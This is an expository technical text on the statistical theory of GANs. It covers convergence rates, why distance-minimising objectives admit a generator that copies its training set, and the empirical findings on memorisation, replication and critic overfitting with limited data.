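The duplicated faces did not match their nearest neighbours in the training set, so these GANs had collapsed without copying the training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, diversity varied greatly by class. A GAN trained with class labels produced duplicates in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, and in batches of 500 for aeroplanes and ships.

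The experiment also varied the size of the critic while keeping the rest of DCGAN fixed. The number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the critic's size before levelling off. This is the dependence on $p$ that the theorem suggests, although one architecture and one dataset are weak evidence. But to fool the best critic with a million weights at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires 100 million outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is hundreds of times more than the test found for DCGAN. Training evidently produced much less variety than this, and the theorem does not explain why.

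The test can greatly underestimate the number of different images a generator can produce. For example, a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself will produce a duplicate in about 60% of batches of 20. Repeating one image so often is also a fault. The test also needs sharp images. When it was applied to generated bedroom images, the result was inconclusive because the closest pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern. That pattern appeared in 43 of 900 samples.

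All these estimates are for GANs from 2017 or earlier. They do not apply to R3GAN and its successors, which have different losses and much larger networks.

### Rates for smooth densities

The statistical literature asks a more demanding question, namely how close any method can get to $P^*$ with $n$ examples. A rate is minimax optimal if no method has a better one on its own worst case. Liang found this rate for densities on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ with smoothness $\alpha$ and critics with smoothness $\beta$, where $\beta=1$ corresponds to the Wasserstein distance. It is the larger of

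$$n^{-(\alpha+\beta)/(2\alpha+d)}\quad\text{and}\quad n^{-1/2}.$$

The error falls faster with more data when either the density or the critics are smoother. In ten dimensions with $\beta=1$, a thousand times more data halves the error if the density is rough ($\alpha=0$) and divides it by eight if $\alpha=5$. When $\beta$ is at least $d/2$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$ for every density, but such smooth critics are much worse at detecting differences between distributions.

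Training on the raw examples does not exploit the smoothness of $P^*$. For GANs trained against $P_n$, Liang's bound is $n^{-\beta/d}$ (or $n^{-1/2}$ with a logarithmic factor, if that is larger) for every $\alpha$. Training against a smoothed version of $P_n$ achieves the optimal rate. One way to smooth $P_n$ is to add fresh Gaussian noise to each training image every time a batch uses it, which spreads the example's probability over nearby points. In the running example, spreading each of the four training points evenly over its quarter of the interval recovers $P^*$ exactly, but exact recovery is not possible with real data.

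In a follow-up paper, Liang showed that, for $\beta<d/2$, estimating the distance between two unknown distributions is almost as hard as learning a distribution to the same accuracy. So with Lipschitz critics in more than two dimensions, a modest test set is not enough to estimate a generator's distance from $P^*$ accurately, however the generator was trained.

Liang also bounds the total variation distance for GANs in which both players are networks, and here the size of the generator returns. Up to constants, the expected squared distance is at most the sum of three terms:

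- the error with which the critic class can approximate $\log(p^*/p_G)$, where $p^*$ and $p_G$ are the densities of the target and the generator, for the *worst* generator in the class;
- an error that depends on how well the best generator fits $P^*$;
- a statistical error of order $\sqrt{V\log n/n}$, where $V$, the pseudo-dimension, measures the size of the critic class. This assumes plenty of latent vectors.

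Enlarging the generator class reduces the fitting error, but it also adds generators that the critic cannot evaluate accurately, so the critic must grow too, which requires more training data. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both bounds are vacuous if the generator's outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface or a finite set of points, since the ratio of densities is then infinite or undefined. Liang gives a version for the Hellinger distance that avoids the infinite ratio.

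### Rates for data with few intrinsic dimensions

Photographs have thousands of pixels but probably far fewer independent ways to vary. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yang, 2022) derived rates that improve when the data have this kind of structure. With no assumption about a density, a GAN with networks of suitable size reaches $n^{-\beta/d}$ or $n^{-1/2}\log n$, whichever is larger. This improves on Chen and colleagues' earlier rate of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ with logarithmic factors. If the data lie near a set of lower dimension $d^*$, then $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the rate, up to a logarithm. Here $d^*$ is the Minkowski dimension, which means that the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover the set grows like $r^{-d^*}$.

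Yang proved that generator networks can turn a low-dimensional latent distribution into an approximation of any high-dimensional one, as measured by W1 or the MMD. For f-divergences, this is impossible if the latent dimension is below the intrinsic dimension of the data.

Covering the whole set can take many more balls than covering most of the probability. A distribution that gives probability $2^{-k}$ to each whole number $k=1,2,3,\dots$ needs infinitely many small balls to cover all its points, but only about ten to cover 99.9% of its probability. Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024), in *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models*, therefore use a notion of dimension that can leave out a shrinking share of the probability. They show that the W1 error is at most of order $n^{-1/s}$ for every $s$ above this dimension, if some smooth generator can produce $P^*$.

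Halving the W1 error takes $2^{3072}$ times more data in 3,072 dimensions, but only about a million times more in 20 dimensions. Even that is infeasible, and Chakraborty and Bartlett warn that the constants they leave out may grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

This rate is also no better than the training set's, since the W1 distance from $P_n$ to $P^*$ shrinks equally fast. The theorem allows a very large generator, with on the order of $n\log n$ weights if the latent vector has about as many coordinates as the data have intrinsic dimensions and the true generator is merely Lipschitz. Chakraborty and Bartlett call such networks interpolating, meaning that they can fit the training data.

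### Minimax Wasserstein GANs and their extensions

A GAN can benefit from both smoothness and low dimension. Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard proved in 2024 that a Wasserstein GAN with carefully chosen networks is minimax optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when $P^*$ is the distribution of the output of a smooth generator with $k$ latent coordinates. If the true generator has smoothness $\alpha+1$, the W1 rate is $n^{-(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+k)}$, which has the same form as Liang's with $k$ in place of $d$.

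With $k=20$ and $\alpha=10$, ten times more data divides the error by 1.9, but divides the distance from the training set to $P^*$ by only 1.12. A generator that copies its training set therefore cannot achieve the faster rate. However, the proof requires limiting the networks to suitably regular functions, which the usual training loop does not do.

*Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning* (Tamano and Imaizumi, 2026) extends this result to conditional distributions. In its medical-style example, the generator should produce the whole range of possible outcomes for each combination of a treatment and a patient's characteristics. The loss averages the W1 distances computed within each combination and never matches outcomes from different combinations.

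If patients' characteristics have only finitely many combinations, the problem splits into a separate unconditional problem for each combination, using only the examples with that combination, and the method is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. If the characteristics vary continuously, Tamano and Imaizumi divide them into cells and train on each cell's data, which adds an error because patients in the same cell are treated as alike.

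For some uses, a guarantee about the distance is enough. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a statistic by recomputing it on many artificial datasets, and *Generative bootstrap processes* (Lin and Han, 2026) gives conditions under which a fitted generator can supply these datasets. For a bounded family of statistics, the variances and covariances under the generator must converge to those under $P^*$, and the fluctuations must be controlled across the whole family at once. Convergence in W1 is enough for the first condition if the functions that define the statistics are continuous.

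Lin and Han verify the conditions for Wasserstein GANs and other models. The classical bootstrap, which redraws the original data points at random, is the special case in which the generator copies its training set.

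## Why minimising the distance does not rule out copying

A generator is a *copier* if its model distribution is exactly $P_n$. The staircase in the running example is a copier. A copier has the lowest possible training loss under every integral probability metric. It is useful to a statistician running a bootstrap, but not to someone who wants new images.

### A training loss of zero

If the generator's distribution equals $P_n$, every critic has the same average score on both, so the distance is 0. This is the minimum, because the distance over a class closed under sign change is never negative. If the class separates all distributions, $P_n$ is the only minimiser. Otherwise, other distributions may also reach the minimum.

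The copier remains a minimiser under the penalties and losses in current use. The two-sided gradient penalty applies to any slope other than 1, so a linear critic with slope 1 incurs no penalty. Either that critic or its negative has a gap of at least 0 against any generator, so the objective never falls below 0. The copier reaches this minimum because every critic's gap against it is 0. The same holds for the one-sided penalty, R1 and R2, where a flat critic has a gap of 0 and incurs no penalty. In the relativistic loss, a flat critic reaches $\log\frac12$ against any generator. No critic can do better against the copier, because both samples in each pair come from the same distribution, so the difference in their scores averages 0, and $\log\sigma$ is concave.

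In *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination*, Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan (2020) begin with two requirements: the learned distribution must be easy to sample from, and the measure of error must have an interpretation as a sampling error. Drawing training examples at random meets both, so they add that the samples must differ from the training examples, a requirement they call "perhaps the hardest to translate into a statistical language". Similarly, *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) points out that practical training with the 2014 loss uses the empirical objective, which guarantees only that the generator should reproduce the training samples.

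*Generalization and Memorization* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new inputs. The difference seems to be that a classifier that labels every training photograph correctly can still label other photographs in many ways, some of them good, whereas fitting $P_n$ perfectly fixes the probability of every possible output of a generator.

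### The perfect generator has a higher loss

With 1-Lipschitz critics, the perfect generator $G(z)=z$ has a training loss of 1/16 and the copier has a loss of 0. Now consider the generators in between. Let $P_w$ spread each training point's quarter of the probability evenly over an interval of width $w$ centred on that point. At $w=1/4$ the four intervals fill $[0,1]$ and $P_w=P^*$. At $w=0$ it is $P_n$. For widths in between,

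$$W_1(P_w,P_n)=\frac w4,\qquad W_1(P_w,P^*)=\frac1{16}-\frac w4 .$$

Narrowing the intervals lowers the training loss and raises the distance to $P^*$ by the same amount. When the loss has halved, at $w=1/8$, every output is a near copy of a training sample.

The even spacing favours the perfect generator, because no four equally weighted points are closer to the uniform distribution in W1 than these. Four random draws from $P^*$ are on average about 0.16 away, two and a half times as far.

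For W1 the link between low loss and near copies is general. Any plan that moves $P_G$ onto $P_n$ must carry each output to some training point, and so at least as far as the nearest one. Hence

$$W_1(P_G,P_n)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\Big[\min_i\|G(z)-x_i\|\Big].$$

Meehan and colleagues compare that average distance with the average for fresh draws from $P^*$. In the running example, fresh draws average 1/16, which is also the perfect generator's loss. Any generator with a lower loss therefore has outputs that are too close to the training points, meaning closer on average than fresh draws. With a less regular sample, a generator can have a somewhat lower loss than the perfect one without its outputs being too close, because the perfect generator's loss is then larger than the average distance from fresh draws to the nearest training point. The inequality also applies only to the true W1. On photographs,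 trained critics recover only a fraction of it, so a low value during training is not evidence of near copies.

### What a smaller critic class changes

The table gives the training loss of three generators in the running example. The kernel row gives the squared MMD.

| Critic class | Perfect generator | Copier | Generator stuck at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions, slope at most 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
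| One ReLU neuron, slope at most 1 | 1/128 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Unit ball of the energy-distance kernel | 1/192 | 0 | 3/32 |
| 1-Lipschitz functions | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 |
| All functions with values in $[0,1]$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the largest class of functions, the perfect generator does no better than a stuck generator that always produces the same number. Under the smallest, these two and the copier all tie. The perfect generator beats the stuck one only under the classes in between, and it does not beat the copier under any class. The choice of class affects only the size of the copier's advantage.

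Even the tie in the top row depends on the sample's average being exactly 1/2. The average of four random draws from $P^*$ has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 0.14. If the average differs from 1/2, the perfect generator has a positive loss under linear critics, while the copier still has a loss of 0, as does a generator that always outputs the sample's average.

For any class $\mathcal F$, the copier's advantage over the perfect generator is $d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,P_n)$, the distance from $P^*$ to its own sample. For the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the root mean square of this distance is at most $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.0045 with 50,000 examples. With a small class, copying therefore gains little over the perfect generator, but the objective does not penalise it.

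### Guarantees that the copier also satisfies

The bounds on how much training data the distance needs control this same quantity, so they hold for the copier too. The copier satisfies the bound of Zhang and colleagues, whose proof allows a distance from $P^*$ up to twice the copier's. It also generalises in the sense of Arora and colleagues because, given enough examples, its neural distances to $P_n$ and $P^*$ are both close to 0.

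Some proofs that GANs converge to $P^*$ work by letting the generator fit the training set. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions*, bound the trained generator's error by a sum of four terms:

- the optimisation error;
- the error with which the critic network approximates the critics used for evaluation;
- the distance from $P_n$ to the closest distribution that the generator class contains;
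- the distance from $P^*$ to $P_n$.

If the class contains a generator that copies the training samples, the third term is 0. Their main theorem allows generators whose width squared times depth, roughly the number of weights, grows in proportion to $n$, and these generators need only a single latent number as input. The bound does not penalise a generator for fitting $P_n$ too well.

Held-out data may not distinguish the copier from the perfect generator either. Suppose we draw $m$ new examples from $P^*$ and measure the MMD from them to each model. For any kernel, the mean squared MMD is proportional to $1/m$ for the perfect generator and to $1/m+1/n$ for the copier. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 held-out ones, the copier's root mean square distance is therefore only 10% larger. If the kernel responds to just a few broad features of the images, the distance varies by much more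 than 10% from one held-out set to another. Meehan and colleagues report the same weakness in three scores that practitioners use: the Inception score, the FID and the precision-and-recall test. All three compare samples in aggregate and give good results to a model that produces only slight variations of its training set.

Without smoothness assumptions, the copier is about as good an estimate of $P^*$ as any, even under a stronger distance such as Wasserstein. In *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, Singh and Póczos (2018) compared $P_n$ with every possible estimator of $P^*$ from $n$ examples, assuming only a limit on how widely the distribution spreads. They found that $P_n$ typically has the best worst-case rate. They also remark that in many cases $P_n$ is already optimal up to a constant factor, even though smoothing the sample might seem likely to reduce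 the error.

The same holds if $P^*$ comes from a Lipschitz generator with $d$ latent coordinates. For $d>2$ the copier's W1 error is of order $n^{-1/d}$, and no method has a better rate. In *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*, Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2024) use the triangle inequality to show that any generator attaining this rate lies within a constant times $n^{-1/d}$ of the training distribution $P_n$. Such a generator need not copy, as their method with a smooth inverse demonstrates.

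### Smooth densities

The copier stops being optimal once $P^*$ has a smooth density. *How Well Can Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Densities* (Liang, 2017) attributes this to the usual proof technique, which in effect treats the true density as if it were as rough as the training distribution. In *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance*, Niles-Weed and Berthet (2019) built a better estimator from wavelets, which are short waves at many scales. In three or more dimensions, for densities that stay above some positive value, its W1 error falls at the minimax rate that Liang found for smooth densities. With a million examples, ten dimensions and smoothness 5, that rate gives an error of 0.016, against 0.25 for the copier, ignoring constants.

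A generator with finitely many outputs can attain the optimal rate in this distance, up to logarithmic factors, if it draws them from a good estimate of $P^*$ instead of replaying the $n$ examples. Niles-Weed and Berthet also drew points from a smooth estimate and gave each the same probability. For densities of smoothness below 1, fewer than order $n^2$ such points are enough to attain this rate.

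Where better estimators exist, a strong distance to held-out data can distinguish them from the copier if the held-out set is large enough. In the running example, the W1 distance to 1,000 held-out draws is about 0.01 for the perfect generator, whose distribution is $P^*$, and between 0.05 and 0.07 for the copier. This comparison fails in high dimensions. In the Gaussian example that Arora and colleagues used, two independent draws are almost always about 1.41 apart, so for any held-out set of realistic size, the perfect generator and the copier both have a W1 distance between 1.1 and about 1.41.

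### Closeness to $P^*$ and novelty

Suppose two people each draw 50,000 images from $P^*$, and a generator outputs exactly the second person's images, each equally often. The generator is a copier if it was trained on the second person's images, but it has copied nothing if it was trained on the first person's, although it would then be very unlikely to produce this output. Its distance from $P^*$ is the same in both cases under every IPM. No distance between $P_G$ and $P^*$ can therefore measure copying, because copying also depends on which examples were in the training set.

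The training loss depends on those examples, but a small value does not show copying. If $P^*$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the 50,000 training points are evenly spaced, the perfect generator has a W1 loss of 1/200,000, and all its outputs lie within 1/100,000 of a training point. It is not copying, since fresh draws from $P^*$ come just as close. When the data are discrete, even exact repeats need to be compared with the rate expected from $P^*$. If $P^*$ is uniform over a million short messages and the training set contains 50,000 different ones, a perfect generator will repeat a training message 5% of the time.

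An IPM also gives little weight to rare copying. Let a generator be perfect except that a share $\varepsilon$ of its outputs are random picks from the training set. Every critic's gap shrinks in proportion, so

$$d_{\mathcal F}\big(P^*,\,(1-\varepsilon)P^*+\varepsilon P_n\big)=\varepsilon\,d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,P_n).$$

With 50,000 scans, a Gaussian kernel and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the root mean square MMD is at most 0.000045. One in every hundred outputs would still be a real patient's scan, which a hospital would regard as a serious leak.

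Assuming that the generator has a density does not ensure that its samples are new. Schreuder and colleagues explain that most earlier theory made this assumption, under which the total variation distance between $P_G$ and $P_n$ takes its largest value. This guarantees only that the outputs are not exact copies of training examples. A generator that adds slight noise to training examples also has a density, so it can still produce near-copies.

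### A generator that never sees the data

Only the critic receives the training examples, but its slope can still lead the generator to them. Suppose the running example starts at the perfect generator, $G(z)=z$, and a 1-Lipschitz critic is trained to its optimum. The best critic is the zigzag that peaks at the four training points, so the generator's next step leaves the perfect solution and moves every output towards its nearest training point.

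Yang and E proved that a model that learns only from the critic's scores can converge to $P_n$ as training continues. They replaced the generator with a probability density that can take any shape. The density rises where the critic's score is high and falls where it is low. Their critic belongs to a kernel class, with a penalty on its norm, and is always at its optimum, so the loss is half the squared MMD.

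This answers the objection as far as information is concerned, since the density had no other access to the data. But a generator network might not follow the same path, because changing its weights moves many outputs at once, whereas a free density can change at one point alone.

### A critic class that goes "beyond memorizing samples"

Zhang and colleagues write that the critic class should be "small enough to go beyond memorizing samples". They prove that a generator with a low training loss over a small class is also close to $P^*$ in the same distance, which does not rule out copying. For this result to be useful, some generator other than the copier must be able to reach a low loss. Under the class of all functions with values in $[0,1]$, no generator with a density can, because its loss is always 1. Under a small class, the perfect generator's loss is almost as low as the copier's.

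The phrase is therefore fair if it means that memorising is no longer the only way to succeed. But the outputs may still be copies, since a generator that copies its training data also satisfies the bound.

Arora and colleagues treat the small gap between $P^*$ and its sample as a failure of the critic, which cannot detect that a generator has too few distinct outputs. Yang and E call the small gap an advantage, because the generator's training signal then depends little on which examples were sampled. The two readings are compatible, because a critic that cannot distinguish the sample from $P^*$ does not push the generator towards the sample, and does not penalise the generator if it reproduces the sample anyway.

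### A generator that cannot represent $P_n$

If the generator is continuous and its latent vectors fill a cube, its outputs form a connected set. Schreuder and colleagues point out that such a generator cannot exactly produce $P_n$ or any other distribution on a finite list of points. It can still come very close. In the running example, we can join the steps of the staircase with ramps of slope $L\ge1$. The ramps take up a share $3/(4L)$ of the latent vectors, and the W1 training loss is $3/(64L)$. With $L=10$, 92.5% of the outputs are exact copies and the loss is below 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for the perfect generator.

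Even if the generator's slope is limited to 1, the training loss can favour the wrong generator. The generator that equals $z$ between 1/8 and 7/8 and is constant outside that range never has a slope above 1, and its loss is 3/64, less than the perfect generator's 4/64.

The generator's size is a more serious obstacle to copying. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2017) describes a network that replays a stored list of $m$ images. It divides the latent space into $m$ regions of equal probability and outputs the image assigned to the region that contains $z$. For images with $d$ values each, this takes on the order of $md$ weights. For 50,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, $md$ is about 150 million. Large modern generators are big enough for that, but a generator with a few million weights is not, unless the images compress well.

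The construction also works when training includes an encoder, a network that maps each image back to a latent vector. Researchers had hoped that having to recover the latent vector would force the generator to learn meaningful features and keep its variety. Arora, Risteski and Zhang assume that images carry a little random noise, for example in every hundredth pixel. Their encoder outputs this noise as the latent vector, and their generator writes its latent vector into the same pixels of a stored image. A critic with $p$ weights that takes images paired with latent vectors as input then measures a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ if the list of stored images has length on the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

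Vardanyan and colleagues expect a rich class of generators to contain one whose W1 distance from $P_n$ is very small or zero. Limited capacity therefore protects against copying only when the generator is small relative to the dataset, or when its design excludes even approximate copiers. Even if the network can represent a copier, training may not find it. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) cites an argument by Nagarajan and colleagues that memorising the training data is harder for a generator than learning to produce realistic unseen data.

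### Losses without a critic

Copying the training examples minimises any loss that is lowest when the model's distribution matches the training data, with or without a critic. Stéphanovitch and Aamari (2026), in *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows*, note that the update in a drifting model vanishes when the generated and real samples coincide, so a generator that reproduces the training set receives no correction. Their theorems concern how fast the method approaches $P^*$ with unlimited data, where this problem cannot arise.

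Maximum likelihood has the same fault in an extreme form. Meehan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that places a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ on each training example. In the running example with $\sigma=0.01$, the average log density at the training points is 2.3, compared with 0 under the true density, and it grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. The standard remedy is to compute the likelihood of held-out examples, most of which fall in the gaps between the narrow Gaussians and get a density close to 0. A GAN has no density to evaluate, so any check for copying has to use its samples.

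## Why trained generators often stop short of copying

A generator that copies the training images has the lowest loss, but GAN training rarely ends there. Majhi and Bagchi's small GANs, for example, made no copies, whereas their diffusion model did. Training would reach the minimum with unlimited time and networks that can represent any function. In practice training is short, the critic responds slowly to individual images, and the generator is a continuous function that would have to concentrate its outputs on isolated points. When data are scarce, the critic often breaks down before the generator's outputs get close to the training images.

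### A weak critic delays copying

In Yang and E's simplified model, a free density $p_t$ takes the generator's place and an optimal critic makes the loss a squared MMD. The density moves towards $P^*$ first and towards the training points only later. At a point $x$, it rises at the rate

$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim P_n}[k(x,Y)]-\mathbb E_{Y\sim p_t}[k(x,Y)],$$

which is proportional to the best critic's score at $x$.

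The running example goes through both stages. Suppose the density starts as the ramp $p_0(x)=2x$, which puts too much probability on the right, and the kernel is the energy-distance kernel. Any density on $[0,1]$ is a sum of waves $\cos(j\pi x)$, and the rule above corrects each wave separately. After time $t$, a fraction $e^{-t/(j\pi)^2}$ of wave $j$'s error remains, so broad waves converge quickly and fine ones slowly. Most of the ramp's error is in the broadest wave, $j=1$, which has a time constant of about 10. The uniform distribution and $P_n$ first differ at $j=8$, a wave that peaks at the four training points and has a time constant of about 632.

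At $t=50$, less than 1% of the first wave's error remains, while the wave that peaks at the training points has reached only 8% of its final height. Someone who stops there has a roughly flat density, and someone who waits for several thousand units of time has four spikes. With $n$ evenly spaced points the second time constant is $4n^2$ times the first, so more data postpones copying. (Randomly drawn points also distort the broad waves, by amounts of order $1/\sqrt n$.)

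Yang and E proved a general result for samples in the $d$-dimensional unit cube and a critic built from random ReLU neurons. They compared the real run with an imaginary one that starts from the same density but trains on $P^*$ itself. The imaginary run approaches $P^*$. The real run drifts away from it at a speed of at most $c/\sqrt n$, because the two critics differ only by the sampling error in the neurons' average outputs. Adding the two effects gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

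$$W_2(P^*,P_t)\ \le\ \sqrt d\left(\frac{\|p^*-p_0\|}{\sqrt t}+\frac{c\,t}{\sqrt n}\right),\qquad c=4\sqrt{2\log 2d}+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}.$$

$W_2$ is the square root of the least average squared distance that mass must move. Because $p_t$ can be negative in places, $P_t$ is the probability distribution closest to it. The norm $\|p^*-p_0\|$ measures how large a combination of neurons is needed to express the difference between the target and starting densities.

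The first term falls with time and the second rises. They balance at a time of order $(n/\log d)^{1/3}$, and stopping at that time gives an error of order $(\log d/n)^{1/6}$, multiplied by $\sqrt d$ and a power of the norm. Eight times more data doubles the best stopping time. Halving the error takes 64 times more data, whereas a generator that copies the training samples needs about $2^d$ times more in high dimensions.

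With unlimited training time, the density converges to $P_n$. The copier's error shrinks only at about the rate $n^{-1/d}$, so in high dimensions, with enough data, the early-stopped density is closer to $P^*$ than the copier is. The error must therefore rise again as the density approaches $P_n$. The rising bound alone would not prove this, since the bound may be loose.

The theorem's rate is more informative than the numerical values of its bound. For 32×32 colour images, with 50,000 examples and a norm of 1, the best value of the bound is 84% of $\sqrt d$, the largest distance possible in the cube.

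Yang and E also let the critic and the density learn at the same speed, penalising only the critic's squared scores. Their Proposition 5 shows that an optimal critic would make this loss infinite, but the loss stays finite if the critic never reaches its optimum. The best stopping time is of order $(n/\log d)^{1/4}$, with an error of order $(\log d/n)^{1/8}$. If training continues, the density still ends at $P_n$.

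A stronger distance would remove the delay. If the model followed the gradient of the squared $W_2$ distance to $P_n$, it would move along the shortest path from its starting point to the training distribution. Yang and E argue that the error along this path would fall with more data about as slowly as the copier's error.

This is why they consider a weak critic an advantage, whereas Arora and colleagues saw it as a problem because it fails to detect lost diversity. Which view matters more seems to depend on where the generator starts. A generator with a broad, smooth distribution moves towards $P^*$, but one that has collapsed onto a large enough set of well-chosen outputs gets almost no signal to spread out again. The advantage is also temporary, because the generator never stops drifting slowly towards the training points.

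The analysis so far covers a density without a generator network. With a generator, Yang and E show that the gradients computed from $P_n$ and from $P^*$ still differ only by order $1/\sqrt n$, which suggests that the two runs again separate at a rate of order $1/\sqrt n$. They call this argument heuristic because their proof needs convexity, and the loss is generally not convex in the generator.

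### What a generator would have to learn in order to copy

The generator network may be a further obstacle to copying. Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow (2018), in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, treat copying as a task that the generator has to learn from example latent vectors. Suppose that, after training on $M$ latent vectors, the generator maps each of them to one of the $n$ training images. It will then be used on fresh latent vectors, and it copies only if it maps those to training images too. This is a form of generalisation, and a generator can fail at it.

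The usual way to guarantee generalisation is uniform convergence, which here means that for every generator in the class, the share of copies among the $M$ training latent vectors is close to the share among all latent vectors. Nagarajan and colleagues proved, under a regularity condition on the generators, that for some generator in the class the two shares differ by at least order $n/M$, minus a term of order $1/\sqrt M$. Such a guarantee therefore needs at least on the order of $n$ latent vectors. They also proved that a generator trained on enough latent vectors copies on most fresh ones, so longer training makes copying more likely.

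By comparison, they argue that a number of latent vectors that does not grow with $n$ can be enough to train a generator to produce realistic images that are not copies, if the critic has not overfitted.

The first theorem limits only what one method of proof can guarantee, so a generator trained on fewer latent vectors might still copy. Nagarajan and colleagues note, for instance, that a model biased towards piecewise-constant functions might need just one latent vector per training image to do so.

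Their experiment suggests that neural networks are not biased in that way. They fixed a set of latent vectors and trained a GAN on that set alone until the generator reproduced a dataset of 7 regularly arranged points. Then they gave the generator new latent vectors. When the fixed set was small, the outputs formed a single blob that covered all the points. With a larger set they formed a ring, and with about 50,000 latent vectors in the set they matched the 7 points.

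From this they estimate that about 5,000 latent vectors are needed per training point (50,000 divided by 7 is closer to 7,000), and hence on the order of $10^8$ for a dataset of 50,000. With batches of 64, $10^8$ latent vectors take about 1.6 million generator steps, which is long but feasible. The true figure could be very different in either direction, though, because the estimate extrapolates from 7 regularly spaced points to 50,000 images. Nagarajan and colleagues advise against training a large generator for too many iterations on fresh latent vectors, and suggest drawing them from a fixed set of moderate size if training has to be long.

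The blob and the ring are what one would expect from a continuous generator, because its outputs form a connected set and so must include some between the training images. A steep enough generator can confine these outputs to an arbitrarily small part of latent space, but it can't eliminate them.

The slope a generator needs to produce near copies depends only weakly on the size of the dataset. Suppose the latent vectors are Gaussian, 90% of the outputs are near copies spread evenly over the training images, and the regions of near copies around any two images are at least a distance $g$ apart. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the smallest probability a layer around a set can have, then implies that the generator's slope must reach at least about $8g$ for 7 images and about $20g$ for 50,000. A network can easily be that steep, so continuity alone does little to prevent near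 copying.

Training may still be slow to find such a function. In the running example, the staircase with ramps of slope $L$ has a W1 loss of $3/(64L)$. If gradient descent acted directly on $L$, the slope would grow like the cube root of the training time, so each halving of the loss would take seven times as long as all the training before it. This is because only latent vectors that land on a ramp contribute a gradient that steepens it, and they become rarer as the ramps narrow.

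### Copying falls as the dataset grows

The theory predicts less copying with more data, and experiments on real GANs support this. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, trained two large image GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, on photographs of celebrities, flowers and bedrooms. Earlier studies had mostly found that GANs did not replicate training images unless the training procedure was changed substantially. They found that the percentage of replicated images falls exponentially as the dataset grows in size and complexity, with the same decay factor for every combination of GAN and dataset.

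If copying falls with dataset size $n$ as $re^{-an}$, and $a$ is already known from other architectures, measuring copying at one dataset size is enough to find $r$. The formula then gives the size at which copying becomes negligible. Feng and colleagues propose using their result this way to estimate the smallest dataset that prevents replication. The estimate is reliable only if $a$ carries over to the new architecture, and their experiments cover two architectures from before 2021.

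Feng and colleagues also found that the perceived quality of the images first falls and then rises as the dataset grows. Quality is probably high for very small datasets because the generator can reproduce the training images, and copies of real photographs look real. Good-looking outputs from a small dataset are therefore a reason to check for copying.

### Critics that overfit small datasets

Small datasets also cause a different failure, in which the critic memorises the training images and the generator gets worse. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of 70,000 face photographs. The FID improved in the same way at the start of each run, then stopped improving and got worse, and this happened earlier when there was less data.

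The critic's scores explain the turn. Its scores for real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart as it grew more confident. Its scores for real images outside the training set drifted towards those of generated images, so the critic was recognising particular training images rather than realistic faces in general. Meanwhile, the gradients it passed to the generator became very simple, responding to only a handful of features, so the generator could produce nonsense in every other respect.

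An overfitted critic does not always lead the generator to copy. The best critic against a smooth generator peaks at the training points, and in the running example it is a zigzag with a slope at every output. But a network that has overfitted high-dimensional images can separate the training images from the generated ones without providing a useful slope between them, much as the Jensen–Shannon divergence is flat for the two parallel lines.

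*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) reports an experiment that fits this account. It trained generators on samples from three Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions and varied the size of the training set. Generators trained on fewer samples ended up farther from the training set, although a smaller set would seem easier to overfit. This would happen if the critic memorised the few samples and gave less useful feedback.

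Karras and colleagues found that reducing the critic's capacity generally made the images worse and did not prevent overfitting. They instead distorted every image that the critic saw, real or generated, with a sequence of random rotations, shifts, colour changes and similar transformations, each applied with probability $p$. They adjusted $p$ during training so that the critic gave positive scores to about 80% of the training images, because a higher percentage is a sign of overfitting.

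| Dataset | Training images | FID without augmentation | FID with adaptive augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetFaces (faces in works of art) | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| BreCaHAD (breast cancer tissue) | 1,944 crops from 162 images | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| AFHQ Dog | about 5,000 | 19.37 | 7.40 |

With 140,000 images (the 70,000 faces and their mirror images), all the augmentations were harmful, presumably because the critic had no overfitting to cure.

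Augmentation makes the critic's task harder, but a generator that copies the training set is still a minimiser. Karras and colleagues showed that the generator can learn to produce clean images, even though the critic almost never sees one, if the distortion is invertible as an operation on *distributions*. Replacing an image with a black square 90% of the time destroys most individual images, but ignoring the black squares recovers the original distribution. The gap that any critic can find between real and generated images is then exactly a tenth of what it was. Rotating every image by a random multiple of 90 degrees is not invertible, because nobody could tell afterwards which way up the originals were, but this can be fixed by rotating only some of the images, so that upright ones are the most common.

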